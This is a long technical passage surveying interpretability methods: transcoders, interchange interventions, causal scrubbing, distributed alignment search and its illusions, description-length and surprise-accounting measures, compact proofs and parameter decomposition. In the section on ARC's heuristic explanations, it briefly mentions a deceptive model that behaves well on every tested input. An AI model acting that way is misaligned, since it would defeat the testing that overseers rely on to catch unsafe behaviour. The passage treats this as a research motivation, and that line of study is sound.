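*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares transcoders with a simpler copy of an MLP block, which keeps only the block's most active neurons and corrects their combined output with one trained linear map. In Gemma 3 4B, this copy reproduced the block's output less accurately than transcoders did, but it kept the model's predictions closer to the original's. Some of what transcoders reproduce therefore seems to make no difference to the model's behavior. Without the correction, the neurons did worse than transcoders on both measures, as Ameisen and colleagues had found.

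Many transcoder features were close copies of single neurons. In the later layers of Gemma 3 4B, these copies accounted for more than half of all feature activations. They tended to reappear when Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a new transcoder from a different random start, and they responded to small changes in the input much as the MLP block did. The other features varied more between training runs and matched the block's responses poorly. Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't test shifted text, but this mismatch is a reason to distrust those other features on new inputs. If a simplified model gives the right output for an input but responds wrongly to small changes, its output will soon become wrong as the input changes.

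The other features are still often interpretable. For 76 percent of the common two-word phrases tested, the researchers found a transcoder feature that activated most strongly on that phrase, but they found almost no neurons that did the same. We can use a feature like this to identify accurately which phrase is in the text without learning what the MLP block does with it.

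## Can swapping internal states separate a mechanism from a flexible fit?

Researchers can intervene on a feature to find out what a network does with it. In an interchange intervention, they swap in the internal state from another input, and a good explanation should predict the exact output that results.

### Swapping a partial sum

Suppose a network adds three digits, a, b and c, and always gets the right answer. One possible explanation is that it adds a and b first, stores the sum in a group of units P, and then adds c. Another is that it adds b and c first. Both explanations predict the same output for every input, so we can't use held-out inputs to determine which is right.

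To test the first explanation, we run the network on a base input of 1, 2 and 4, which gives 7, and on a source input of 4, 5 and 8. We then run it on the base input again, but replace the state of P with its state from the source run. If P holds a + b, we have changed a 3 to a 9, and the network should output 9 + 4 = 13. Other explanations of what P holds lead to other predictions:

| What P holds | Predicted output after the swap |
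|---|---|
| a + b | 9 + 4 = 13 |
| a only | 4 + 2 + 4 = 10 |
| b + c | 1 + 13 = 14 |
| The whole sum | 17 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 7 |

Whether the swap can distinguish two hypotheses depends on the inputs. With a source input of 4, 5 and 7, for example, both "a + b" and "b + c" would predict 13. *MIB* points out that simple ways of choosing the inputs can leave out crucial cases.

Researchers repeat the swap on many pairs of inputs and compute the interchange intervention accuracy:

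IIA = swaps where the network's output matches the algorithm's / all swaps

Here the algorithm's output means its output after the same swap. If the outputs match in 90 out of 100 swaps, IIA is 0.9. On random pairs of two-digit sums, swapping the carry should change the answer only about half the time, so a swap with no effect would still score about 0.5. *MIB* therefore adds pairs where the answer has to change. It also leaves out inputs that the model gets wrong, so its scores don't cover the model's mistakes.

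Even an IIA of 1 shows only what P holds, not whether the network computed it or looked it up.

### Replacing activations with equivalent ones

Causal scrubbing uses swaps that should leave the network's behavior unchanged if the explanation is correct. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues introduced it in 2022 at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*. The explanation must specify which inputs are equivalent at each place in the network. The researchers replace the activations there with those from a random equivalent input and check whether the network behaves as before. If a place is irrelevant under the explanation, they can use any input.

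If P holds a + b, then the inputs 1, 2, 4 and 3, 0, 8 are equivalent at P, because a + b is 3 for both. Replacing the state of P on the first input with its state on the second should leave the output at 7. If P held only a, the output after the swap would be 3 + 2 + 4 = 9, and the explanation would fail.

But suppose an explanation treats every input as a class of its own. Then 1, 2, 4 is equivalent only to itself, so we replace each activation with an identical one and nothing changes. This explanation is a lookup table with 1,000 rows, and it would get a perfect score on any network, even one with random weights. Testing it on new inputs wouldn't lower the score, because each would form its own class too.

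Less extreme explanations can also be finer than necessary. On a network where P really holds a + b, all of these would pass:

| What P holds, according to the explanation | Classes of inputs |
|---|---|
| a + b | 19 |
| a and b separately | 100 |
| a, b and c separately | 1,000 |

Two inputs with the same a and the same b also have the same a + b, so the finer explanations allow only swaps that the first one also allows. Scrubbing can reject an explanation whose classes are too coarse, but not one whose classes are too fine. To rule out the lookup table, we also have to penalize fineness, for example by counting classes.

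Ordinary interchange interventions are sometimes stricter. If P held all three digits and the network computed its output from them, the earlier swap would give 17 instead of 13. But the swap can't distinguish whether P holds the sum a + b or holds a and b separately for the network to add later, since the output would be 13 either way.

### Learning where to swap

Early versions of these tests required researchers to choose P themselves. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that if they test the wrong places, they may miss a structure that the network has. The network might also spread a + b over hundreds of units that hold other information too, so that no group of units works as P.

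Distributed alignment search, or DAS, learns the location from examples:

1. Choose a layer, a position in the text and a number of dimensions, k.
2. Start with a random rotation of the activation space, and take the first k rotated coordinates as the variable.
3. Run the network on a base and a source input, rotate both activations, and replace the base's first k coordinates with the source's.
4. Rotate the result back and let the network finish its computation.
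5. Adjust the rotation to make the algorithm's answer more likely, and repeat with other pairs.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes the result as a low-dimensional subspace where swapping internal states produces the outputs the algorithm would give.

*MIB* tested DAS on multiple-choice questions. The proposed algorithm first finds the position of the right answer and then reads off the letter at that position. Suppose the answer to the base question is the fourth option, D, and the answer to the source question is the second option in a list lettered R, S, T and U. Swapping in the source's position should make the model answer B, while swapping in its answer letter should make the model answer S. In the best layer of each of three models, swapping in the position produced the predicted answer 91 to 100 percent of the time. This is strong evidence for the second step of the algorithm.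 The algorithm defines its first step as a lookup table from questions to positions, so the experiment doesn't show how the models find the right answer.

DAS had the best overall results in the benchmark's comparison. This is unsurprising, since it is the only method compared that learns its features from the algorithm's predicted outputs. But this training also gives DAS more freedom to overfit. If a model's activations have 4,096 dimensions, even a single direction has about 4,000 adjustable numbers.

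### A swap that activates a dormant pathway

DAS can also find a direction that works on new inputs even though the network doesn't use it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion.

Suppose we want to find where a network stores which of two names comes first in a prompt. One of its units is 1 for one order and −1 for the other, but nothing later in the network reads this unit. A second unit is 0 on every normal prompt, although the network would give the other name if the unit became 1. DAS might find the diagonal direction between the two, v = (1, 1)/√2. Swapping along v gives

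new activation = base + (v · source − v · base) v

With a base of (−1, 0) and a source of (1, 0), the difference in parentheses is √2, so the new activation is (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1). The second unit is now 1, although it was 0 on both prompts. The output changes as predicted, but only because the swap uses an unread unit to activate a normally dormant pathway. Testing on held-out prompts wouldn't reveal this, because the first unit reflects the order of the names on those prompts too.

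Makelov and colleagues found a direction like this in GPT-2 Small on the indirect object task. It seemed to represent the position of a name, but it was in an MLP block that, according to earlier work, contributes almost nothing to the task. The block might contain two representations of the position whose effects normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues find this implausible because their results suggest that such directions exist in nearly any MLP block between two components that pass a feature from one to the other.

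The illusion may also explain why other researchers could change a fact by editing a model's weights in places where the fact didn't seem to be stored. Makelov and colleagues show that swapping along one direction is roughly equivalent to such an edit, so the edit might work by activating a dormant pathway.

They don't reject the method altogether. They also used DAS to find a direction for the position of the name, and that direction passed further tests of its role in the computation. They consider swaps inside MLP blocks less safe than swaps in the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads and adds to.

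Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that good explanations can also meet the definition of an illusion. This might happen in the network that adds digits. Suppose P is a single unit that holds a + b, a second unit holds c, and the output is their sum.

| Input | First unit (P) | Second unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
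| Base: 1, 2, 4 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Source: 2, 3, 2 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Base with P swapped | 5 | 4 | 9 |

The output of 9 is correct, because P holds a + b. But we can also describe these activations by the sum and the difference of the two units. The sum determines the output and is 7 on both inputs, so it looks dormant. The difference changes from −1 to 3 but has no effect on the output, so it is disconnected. P's direction combines the two, like the diagonal in the previous example.

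The sum varies on other pairs of inputs, so testing more pairs would show that it isn't always dormant. Even so, the example shows that part of a real variable's direction can fail to affect the output. Wu and colleagues also attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions, but they credit the examples with advancing the field.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

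A rotation is only one way to translate between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables. We can use any function that is invertible, since we have to turn the result of a swap back into activations. Researchers call such a function an alignment map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if we allow every possible alignment map, we can perfectly match any network to any algorithm for its task. The proof makes five assumptions:

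- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer. This is almost certain to be true of transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding.
- At every layer, each possible output can result from some activation.
- The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one spare unit per layer.
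- The network solves the task correctly.

As a rough illustration, suppose our network adds b and c first. By the second assumption, its activations are different for every input, so an alignment map can compute all three digits from them. The map can put a + b in one coordinate and a record of the whole input in the others. When we swap the first coordinate, it changes from 3 to 9, but the record still contains 1, 2 and 4. No real input produces this combination, so we can choose which activation the map turns it back into. We choose an activation that makes the network output 13, and the third assumption guarantees that one exists. If we do this for every possible swap, IIA will be perfect, even though the network never computes a + b.

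The alignment map performs the addition itself, as a powerful enough probe can. Sutter and colleagues call the construction a form of extreme overfitting. Their theorem proves that the map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples or that a learned map would work on new inputs.

They therefore trained flexible maps, built from reversible neural networks, and tested them on held-out data. In one task, the network received two pairs of items and had to output "true" if both pairs matched or neither did. With rotations, the algorithm that compares each pair separately fit a small trained network much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, but with flexible maps it fit almost perfectly in every layer. The most flexible maps also reached an IIA above 80 percent on networks with random weights.

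Another algorithm, which copies the first item and does all the comparing later, never did better than about 50 percent. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on 1,000 swaps, its IIA on those swaps exceeded 99 percent. With 1.28 million swaps, its IIA stayed at or below 55 percent even on the training data. The map could memorize 1,000 swaps, but it probably wasn't large enough to learn the function described in the proof.

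### New sentences and new names

Sutter and colleagues got more surprising results with language models. They tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the indirect object task, using an algorithm that first determines the order in which the names appear. Only the two largest models had learned the task, but flexible maps matched the algorithm perfectly to randomly initialized copies of every model. The theorem doesn't cover these cases because it assumes that the network can solve the task.

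The test sentences were new, but their names had also appeared in the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the results for the largest model changed:

| Test sentences | Random weights, flexible map | Trained weights, flexible map | Trained weights, rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New sentences, familiar names | Near-perfect | Near-perfect | Near-perfect |
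| New sentences, new names | No match found | Perfect | Fairly high |

What the map learned from the random network was apparently specific to particular names, while what it learned from the trained network also applied to other names. This is some of the clearest evidence that held-out tests can show that an explanation has memorized its inputs, as long as the new inputs differ from the old ones in the right way.

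However, a failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one. When Sutter and colleagues repeated the original experiment on five versions of the trained model, they couldn't find a match for one of them, although it had learned the task. They suspect they hadn't trained the map well enough. On the smallest random model, a map's training error hardly changed for about 2,000 steps and then suddenly dropped, so a shorter search would have missed the match.

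*MIB* has a private test set for the indirect object task, with names and objects that don't appear in the public data. This should catch maps that work only for familiar names. For addition, the dataset covers every pair of numbers with up to two digits, so its held-out prompts contain new combinations of familiar numbers. A map could do well on them and still fail on three-digit numbers.

### Restricting the map

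We could also rule out overly flexible maps from the start. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, think it is sensible to allow only linear maps when an explanation is meant to predict unseen cases across a wide range of inputs. They warn that a variable might exist only on the narrow set of inputs used to find it, and that this concern grows as search methods become more powerful. They expect the right restriction to depend on the kind of system and the task.

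An experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports restricting the map. They used a task with two equivalent formulas, where p, q and r each state whether two items match:

(p and q) or (q and r)

q and (p or r)

They trained one network to store the intermediate steps of the first formula in its second layer, and another to store those of the second formula. They then tried to match both formulas to each network. With rotations, the IIA in the second layer was:

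| Network trained to use | IIA for the first formula | IIA for the second formula |
|---|---|---|
| First formula | About 1 | About 0.75 |
| Second formula | About 0.65 | About 1 |

Rotations therefore identified the right formula in both networks. With flexible maps, the two formulas matched almost equally well. But the comparison favors rotations because training had put the intermediate steps in fixed units, where a rotation could easily find them. Networks may store some information in other ways. For example, there is evidence that language models represent the days of the week in a circle. A linear map might miss such a variable, while a more flexible map might appear to find one that isn't there. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

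Sutter and colleagues also compared maps at different points in a model's training. Flexible maps matched the indirect object algorithm at every stage, including before training. The success of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's own accuracy, as we would expect if they detect something the model has learned. But the IIA of linear maps was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so they may be learning part of the task themselves. Sutter and colleagues lean toward trusting the linear maps but acknowledge that they can't formally justify this intuition.

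In a competition based on *MIB*, one team added nonlinear steps to DAS. On questions about cities, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's average IIA from 75 to about 84 percent for continents, and from 58 to 70 percent for countries. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, call for more controls to show that the variables are in the model and not just learned by the map. The most flexible version used its extra network only during training, which may reduce the risk that the map learned the variables itself, but a higher IIA alone can't rule that out.

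### Linear maps that connect unrelated directions

Linear maps can also produce false matches. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested the rule that verbs are singular after "the man" and plural after "the woman", which no competent model of English should follow. Pythia-1B has one direction that separates masculine subjects from feminine ones and another that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can connect the two to create what they call a parasite feature, so that replacing a man with a woman makes plural verbs more likely.

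Their map applied a rotation and then a general linear transformation to just two of the rotated coordinates. It worked well on held-out sentences. New sentences of this kind can't expose the false rule, as new names did with the maps for random networks, because the model does distinguish gender and does control the verb's number, and the map supplies only the connection between them. Plain rotations had weaker and less consistent effects, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that such rotations can also create parasite features, under stricter conditions.

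The illusion that Makelov and colleagues describe depends on a normally dormant pathway. A parasite feature, however, can use directions that the model regularly uses for other purposes, so the activations after a swap may look normal.

The same kind of map found an apparent carry variable in Llama-3.1-8B. *MIB* had found only faint signs of one with DAS, with an IIA of at most 65 percent, and predicted that doing better would take "genuine progress". The new map could control the tens digit much as a carry would. But when Sutter, Yao and colleagues removed the two dimensions the map used, accuracy on two-digit addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. Removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1 percent. Maps of this kind could also make the supposed carry change the answer by amounts other than ten, which a real carry would never do.

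The small drop isn't conclusive, because networks can sometimes compensate for missing parts, and removing a part may have a different effect on other inputs. The model might also represent the carry elsewhere, in a nonlinear form. But the map's success wasn't good evidence that these two dimensions held the carry.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues also moved activations to many points in the two-dimensional space and recorded how the output changed. For a genuine feature (whether a subject is singular or plural), singular prompts lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and plural prompts lay in the region that produces plural ones. For the parasite features, both kinds of prompt lay in a region where the output didn't change. The two kinds of prompt differed along one direction, while the output changed along a roughly perpendicular one.

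## When is a shorter explanation a better one?

Sutter and colleagues trusted linear maps more than flexible ones but couldn't formally justify the preference. One possible justification is that a flexible map takes much more information to specify. If specifying the map takes as much information as listing the answers it accounts for, the map hasn't explained anything. We can make this comparison precise by counting the bits needed for each.

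### Counting bits

The minimum description length principle favors the explanation that gives the shortest complete description of the data:

description length = bits to state the explanation + bits to state what it leaves unexplained

One bit specifies a choice between two equally likely options, so a choice among ten takes log<sub>2</sub> 10 ≈ 3.32 bits. For the network that adds two digits and keeps the last digit of the sum, a table of all 100 answers takes 100 × 3.32 ≈ 332 bits. The rule might take 40 bits in some suitable code, and if the network always follows it, no more bits are needed to list exceptions.

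If the network sometimes breaks the rule, we have to list the exceptions. Each one takes 9.81 bits, with 6.64 bits to state which of the 100 pairs it is and 3.17 bits to state which of the nine wrong answers the network gives.

| Exceptions | Rule plus exceptions | Table |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 bits | 332 bits |
| 10 | 138 bits | 332 bits |
| 29 | 325 bits | 332 bits |
| 30 | 334 bits | 332 bits |

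With 30 exceptions, the table is shorter than the rule plus a list of its exceptions. But we could encode the exceptions more compactly by stating how many there are and then specifying the whole set at once. With that code, the table isn't shorter until there are 61 exceptions.

The network that memorized 60 sums and responded arbitrarily to the other 40 pairs has about 36 exceptions. With the first code, its shortest description is the table, and with the second, it is the rule with exceptions. We can't tell from either result how the network produces its answers, because a network that stored all 100 correct sums would have the same 40-bit description as one that adds.

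A short description that fits all the answers is still good evidence that they aren't random. There are fewer than 2<sup>41</sup> descriptions of 40 bits or less, but there are 10<sup>60</sup>, or about 2<sup>199</sup>, possible records of answers to 60 pairs. If the answers were random, the chance that any description this short would fit all 60 would be less than 1 in 2<sup>158</sup>. This argument only works if we choose the code before seeing the answers, since otherwise we could give any table a one-bit abbreviation.

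### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on mathematical explanations of neural networks, applies a similar idea to the inside of a network. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, published in 2024, gives the formula

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behavior given the explanation

The first term counts the things in the explanation that just happened to work out, which is roughly its number of free choices. The second measures how unlikely the behavior would still be by chance.

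ARC's example is a circuit of logic gates with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. The top and bottom halves of the circuit each combine all eight inputs using seven AND and OR gates, with NOT gates on some of the connections, and a final gate joins the two halves. The gates look random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

| What the explanation points out | Explanation | Behavior | Total |
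|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 256 bits | 256 bits |
| The final gate is an OR gate | 1 bit | 106.25 bits | 107.25 bits |
| Also, the NOT gates follow a pattern | 16 bits | 91.17 bits | 107.17 bits |
| Also, each AND gate in one half matches an OR gate in the other | 23 bits | 0 bits | 23 bits |

With no explanation, each output is equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE, so describing 256 outputs takes 256 bits. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of the four combinations of its inputs, so once we know the gate is OR, each TRUE takes only log<sub>2</sub>(1/0.75) ≈ 0.415 bits. Specifying the OR gate takes one bit because it could have been an AND gate.

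The NOT gates follow a pattern across pairs of matching connections in the top and bottom halves. In each of the eight pairs at the inputs, exactly one connection has a NOT gate. In each of the other seven pairs, either both do or neither does. Specifying these 15 coincidences takes 15 bits. They make the two halves disagree slightly more often than they would by chance, which raises the probability of TRUE from 0.75 to 0.78125.

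Matching the AND and OR gates takes another 7 bits and completes the explanation. The bottom half is the negation of the top half, and "something or its opposite" is always TRUE. ARC built the circuit by choosing the top half at random and negating a copy of it, so there is no reason to expect a shorter explanation.

The pattern of NOT gates helps very little on its own, since it takes 15 bits to describe and saves 15.08. If we had added one pattern at a time and kept only those that clearly helped, we would have stopped at about 107 bits and missed the real explanation. This may matter in practice because ARC hopes to find explanations by gradient descent, which also improves a solution in small steps.

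Surprise accounting keeps the circuit as it is and counts how much of its behavior follows from the way its gates fit together. This differs from choosing a simpler model. The shortest description of the 256 outputs is "always TRUE", which predicts them perfectly but doesn't explain why this particular circuit produces them.

According to ARC, a lookup table is a good enough explanation of a network that has memorized facts unless another explanation has a lower total surprise, perhaps because it uses a pattern in how the network generalizes. In that case, the other explanation is better.

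### Shorter proofs

Another way to measure an explanation is by how much it shortens a proof about the network. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) applies this measure to 151 small transformers, trained from different random starts to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model had one layer with a single attention head and no MLP block, and their average accuracy was 99.92 percent.

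The explanation is simply that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Increasing a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so the largest number usually gets most of the attention. The positions of the numbers hardly matter.

Gross and colleagues used this explanation to prove lower bounds on the model's accuracy. The most direct proof runs the model on all 64<sup>4</sup> inputs, or nearly 17 million. A shorter one uses the fact that the head outputs a weighted average of what it copies. If no single smaller number could outweigh the largest, no mixture of them could either, so the proof only needs to check inputs with at most three different numbers, namely the largest, the last and one other. Even shorter proofs use the pattern of attention and replace parts of the model with simpler approximations.

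The table gives averages over the 151 models. The third column shows roughly how many numbers we would still need to describe a model's behavior if the proof assumes the right structure.

| Proof | Operations | Numbers still needed | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 1 billion | 99.9% |
| Check at most three different numbers | 34 million | 16,000 | 95.3% |
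| Also use the pattern of attention | 2 million | 8,000 | 70.2% |
| Also approximate two parts of the model | 2 million | 8,000 | 61.0% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. This is strong evidence that its assumptions capture something real about the models. The evidence doesn't depend on a held-out set, because a proof covers every input. If an explanation is false, the guarantee based on it will be weak but still true.

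A proof must assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation that replaces the unexplained parts with whatever values do the most damage. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantees tended to be better for models whose attention fit the simple pattern more closely. So the strength of a guarantee partly reflects how faithful the explanation is, but it also reflects the skill of whoever wrote the proof. Without one trick for combining the worst cases of two parts, the guarantee in the third row drops from 70.2 to 34.9 percent, although the explanation is the same.

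A proof can be valid without providing any understanding. A proof that checks every input amounts to a lookup table with nearly 17 million rows. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that a record of every step in a network's computation formally proves that the network gives a certain output for a certain input. Such a record is always available, but it is neither concise nor illuminating. Even the shorter proofs didn't teach Gross and colleagues anything fundamentally new about their models.

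The main obstacle to using such proofs on larger networks is that small errors accumulate. If 10,000 unexplained parts each add or subtract 1 at random, the total will typically be about 100 in either direction. But a proof has to allow for a total of 10,000 unless it can rule that out. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when they approximated several matrices that the model multiplies together. The worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the resulting guarantee was useless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why errors partly cancel out.

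### Estimates instead of proofs

ARC funded this work but concluded that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. It proposes heuristic explanations, which assume that the parts of a network are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection. Similarly, we can estimate that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros by treating them as random, without proving anything about π. When Gabriel Wu, a visiting researcher at ARC, applied this approach to the model that finds the largest number, his estimates came much closer to its true accuracy than the proven bounds did. However, such an estimate may change if someone later points out a new connection.

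ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets a more concrete goal. An explanation should allow an algorithm to estimate a network's average output at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs, in about the same computing time. Suppose a disaster happens only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The disaster then has a probability of 10<sup>−18</sup>, and we would need about 10<sup>18</sup> random inputs to see one. If we know about the three conditions, we can estimate each probability separately with about three million inputs in total.

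An explanation could meet this goal by stating the network's average output, much as some explanations of single answers include the answer. To prevent this, ARC splits the input into two parts, picks a random value for the first, and requires an accurate estimate of the average output over the second. The explanation has to be useful for many values of the first part, and it is too short to list an answer for each.

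ARC's approach also rules out the inference behind held-out testing. If a network outputs 1 on 100 random inputs, we would normally conclude that it almost always does. ARC described its rule in 2026 as never assuming that behavior we haven't seen resembles behavior we have seen. An estimate may count those 100 outputs, but it can't be based on the assumption that other inputs give similar ones. ARC wants this restriction because a deceptive model might behave well on every tested input. It still allows inferences from observed inputs to unseen ones, because the world wasn't trained to fool us and we can learn how often people ask for help with homework only by observation.

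So far, the method works best on untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows, in theory and in experiments, that calculation can beat sampling for wide networks with random weights. ARC has since launched a public contest to improve these algorithms. Random networks are a natural starting point because the assumption that their parts are unrelated is nearly true. In trained networks, an explanation also has to account for the structure that training added, and ARC acknowledged in 2026 that it didn't fully understand a single nontrivial case of this.

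### Description length for probes and autoencoders

Elena Voita and Ivan Titov applied description length to probes in 2020 by counting the bits needed to send a set of labels to a receiver who already has the activations. In one version of their method, the sender transmits the labels in blocks, and the receiver trains a probe on the blocks received so far to predict the next one. If the probe gives the correct label a probability of p, sending that label takes log<sub>2</sub>(1/p) bits.

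This can distinguish two layers on which a probe would eventually reach the same accuracy. For example, one layer of the digit network might contain the sum in a form that is easy to read, while another contains only the two original digits. A probe on the first layer might need 10 examples before it gives the right answer a probability of 0.9. A probe on the second has to learn addition and might need 60. Each label takes 3.32 bits before that point and 0.15 bits afterward, so sending all 100 labels takes about 47 bits with the first layer and 205 with the second.

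In another version, the sender transmits the trained probe, and its parameters count toward the total. Voita and Titov found that the two versions agreed and that both were more stable than accuracy. Counting bits gives us a reason to distrust a probe that computes most of the answer itself. But a short code, like high accuracy, doesn't show that later layers use the information.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) notes, citing work by Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, that sparse autoencoders can also be treated as a form of compression. Researchers usually prefer autoencoders that use fewer dictionary entries per activation, but this can be misleading. With 1,000 entries in the dictionary, naming one takes about 10 bits. If stating its strength takes 8 more, an activation that uses 20 entries takes 360 bits. With a million entries, an activation might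 use only 15, but naming each one takes about 20 bits, for a total of 420. The second autoencoder uses fewer entries but gives longer descriptions, even before we count the bits in its much larger dictionary.

### Dividing a network's weights into parts

An autoencoder compresses the results of a network's computation. Braun and colleagues wanted a short description of the computation itself, so they developed attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which divides up the network's weights. If θ is the list of all the weights, APD writes it as a sum of components:

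θ = P<sub>1</sub> + P<sub>2</sub> + … + P<sub>C</sub>

It trains the components to have three properties:

- They add up to the original weights.
- The network needs as few of them as possible for any one input.
- Each is simple, which means that it involves few directions in the activations and few layers.

APD's components must add up to the network's weights, which limits how finely it can divide a layer. If a layer applies the same linear map to every input, a transcoder can describe it with more and more specialized features, but a parameter decomposition can't keep adding specialized components, because their sum would no longer match the layer's weights.

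Braun and colleagues tested APD on toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew. One network stored 40 features in 10 dimensions, and APD found a component for each feature with almost exactly the right direction, although the components were about 6 percent too small. Another network computed 100 functions with 50 neurons. APD found a component for each function, but some components also partly computed a second function. Getting the correct result often took extensive tuning, which is a serious weakness because in a real network we wouldn't know the correct result and couldn't tell when to stop.

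APD also needed too much computing power for anything but toy networks. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) replaced it with a method that needs less computing power and is less sensitive to its settings. They report that it also avoids the shrinkage and recovers the known mechanisms more accurately.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, May 2026) applied a third version, called VPD, to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. VPD divided the model's weight matrices into about 10,000 active parts, of which the model needed an average of 205 at each token. When the researchers allowed up to four times as many parts, VPD didn't use more of them. Larger transcoder dictionaries, by contrast, produced more and narrower features, and in the extreme case a transcoder could memorize the dataset by using a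 separate feature for each example.

VPD has a stricter test for whether a part is unnecessary. If one part adds 5 to a word's score and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, so they look irrelevant, but removing either one changes the score. VPD therefore requires the output to stay nearly the same whichever unnecessary parts we remove, fully or partly. During training, an optimizer searches for the combinations of removals that change the output most.

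After the prompt "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. When the researchers looked for the parts behind this prediction, they found 6 without the search for damaging combinations and 150 with it. The table shows the probability of "her" when they kept those parts and removed others.

| How they removed the other parts | 6 parts kept | 150 parts kept |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 0.895 | 1.000 |
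| In random combinations | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| In the most damaging combination found | Below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The short explanation also predicts "her" on a new prompt, "The lady lost". It is easy to understand because some of its parts carry the information that a princess is female and others respond to the verb. It would pass most of the tests that researchers use for circuits. But it leaves out many parts that affect the prediction, including some that hold back other predictions. This is why it gives "her" a higher probability than the full model does, just as the one-hot copy of the bracket model outperformed the original.

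The 150-part explanation is also incomplete, and its length depends on how hard the optimizer searches. On ordinary text, 20 steps of searching for damaging combinations produced a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original model, while 160 steps produced 25.3. Braun and colleagues don't think an explanation should have to withstand every possible combination, so someone must choose how strict the test should be. The decomposition also loses some of the model's ability. When they weighted each part by its estimated importance, the decomposed model predicted text about as well as the original model had after 9 percent of its training.

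The announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes the approach as more or less ready for models that people care about. A commenter in the discussion of the paper was less optimistic, because transformers don't seem to use only a few parts at a time, but thought that small transformers might still have short, complete explanations.

### Short in which language?

The number of bits depends on the language we use. Our 40-bit rule assumes a language that already includes addition. If we had to define addition from scratch, the rule might take 350 bits, and the 332-bit table would be shorter. This effect is limited because we can translate between languages. If a program that translates between two languages takes 1,000 bits, switching languages can add at most 1,000 bits to the shortest description. For single digits, that is enough to make the table shorter than the rule.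 But for pairs of five-digit numbers, a table of the last digit of each sum takes about 33 billion bits, and no reasonable choice of language would make it shorter than the rule.

Researchers also make choices like this when they measure a network. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that APD may treat a computation spread over two layers as more complex than the same computation in one layer. ARC's figure of 23 bits depends on the assumption that each gate was a coin flip, but someone who expected circuits to contain negated copies of themselves would find this circuit less surprising.

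A true mechanism can be too long to be worth including. Suppose a network adds correctly except on a rare kind of input, and describing the mechanism behind the exceptions takes 100 bits. If our explanation gives the addition rule's answer a probability of 99.9 percent and splits the rest among the nine other answers, encoding each exception takes about 13 bits. Until the data contain eight exceptions, the shortest description leaves the mechanism out. This is reasonable if we care about average accuracy, but a safety researcher may be looking for exactly those rare cases.

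Short descriptions can also be useless to a reader. ARC gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the training algorithm and a random seed determine every weight in its network, so a short program describes the network completely. But we would have to repeat the training to learn anything from that program. ARC suggests adding a series of longer programs that take less time to run. It also draws on a measure called sophistication, which counts the bits that describe structure but not those that describe randomness. A table of 100 random answers takes 332 bits, but its sophistication is close to zero because "the answers are random" covers everything important about it.

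ARC doesn't expect people to read its explanations. *Competing with sampling* allows an explanation to be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, as long as an algorithm can use it. Such an explanation would be enough to estimate the probability of a disaster, but it wouldn't help a person understand how the network works.

Even if a short explanation exists, we may not be able to find it. Most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn more from the scrambled code than from running it. If a network's weights were like this, studying them wouldn't reveal the mechanism. ARC therefore plans to watch the network during training and record each piece of structure as it appears.

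## What happened when complete explanations of small networks were rechecked?

Researchers have explained small networks that do arithmetic more completely than any others, and have also watched structure appear in them during training. These networks have so few possible inputs that we can check every one, and mathematicians understood the tasks long before anyone trained a network on them. Even so, later researchers disputed or revised several of the explanations.

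### A table first and a rule later

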